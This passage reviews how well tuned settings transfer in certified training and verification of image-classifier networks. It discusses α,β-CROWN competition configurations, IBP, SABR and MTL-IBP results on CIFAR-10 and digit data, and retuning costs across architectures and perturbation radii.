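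The developers of α,β-CROWN choose how to treat hidden bounds partly based on network size and time limit. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), they used integer programs for as many hidden bounds as time allowed and α-CROWN for the rest. By *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), they were combining α-CROWN's hidden bounds with an integer program on smaller networks.

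The α,β-CROWN team published its 2023 competition code separately and recommends it only for reproducing the competition results. This suggests that some choices were specific to the competition, although the code may just be an older version. A high score on the competition's benchmarks doesn't show that the same choices work on other networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN needs careful tuning for strong results, but they used its standard configuration to avoid favouring any training method or architecture.

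### Measured transfer

Published settings transferred fairly well to new code. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with the original settings, ordinary accuracy stayed within 1 point of the published figures and certified accuracy within 2.4 points. At radius 8/255, certified accuracy fell by 1.3 points for IBP and 2.3 for MTL-IBP. These drops are larger than most of the gains from retuning at that radius, though Kaulen and colleagues call the differences negligible.

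Mao and colleagues tested transfer to a smaller architecture by training the five-layer CNN5 with settings tuned for CNN7. Certified accuracy was 92.88 per cent for IBP, 92.62 for SABR and 92.49 for MTL-IBP. These figures appear to be for digits at ε = 0.3, where CNN7 reached 93.7 to 93.9 per cent. The loss of about a point could come from the smaller network or from unsuitable settings, which can't be distinguished without results from a retuned CNN5.

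An older codebase, also with settings tuned for CNN7, did much worse with IBP on CNN5, certifying only 81.81 per cent. With MTL-IBP it reached 91.45 per cent. The IBP result is the clearest failure in these experiments, but the code may have caused it, since the batch normalisation differed too.

Settings also have to work on images not used for tuning. Like most researchers in this field, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images in their main experiments. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. On the test images, the resulting fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, if the final networks were also trained without the set-aside images.

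### Untested transfer

The best settings for different radii are often far apart. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the listed weights of the IBP loss are 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 and 0.22 to 0.5 at 8/255. At the end of ramp-up, CROWN-IBP kept at least 87 per cent of its tighter bounds at 2/255 and at most 6 per cent at 8/255. Settings this different are unlikely to transfer, but Kaulen and colleagues did not test the settings from one radius at the other. The weights of the Shi penalties overlap much more between radii, which could mean that they transfer better or that their exact value matters little.

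König and colleagues tuned the verification settings separately for each image, so they did not test whether one image's settings work on another. On the network with the largest improvement, the tuned tangent points clustered more closely around one value than CROWN's did. A single pair of settings might therefore work for many images, in which case the 150 trials could be run once for all of them instead of once per image.

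The effect of width on the penalty weight is also untested. Kaulen and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 with half and twice as many filters, as well as networks with five and nine layers, but ran a new search for each. The wide network gave very good results across the front, and the standard CNN7 supplied more than half of the combined front for SABR. The searches on the five architectures took about 1,280 hours for MTL-IBP alone. Kaulen and colleagues list configurations only for the standard CNN7, so these don't show whether the best penalty weight changed with width. A few more runs on the wide and narrow networks with the standard network's settings would have shown how much of that retuning was necessary.
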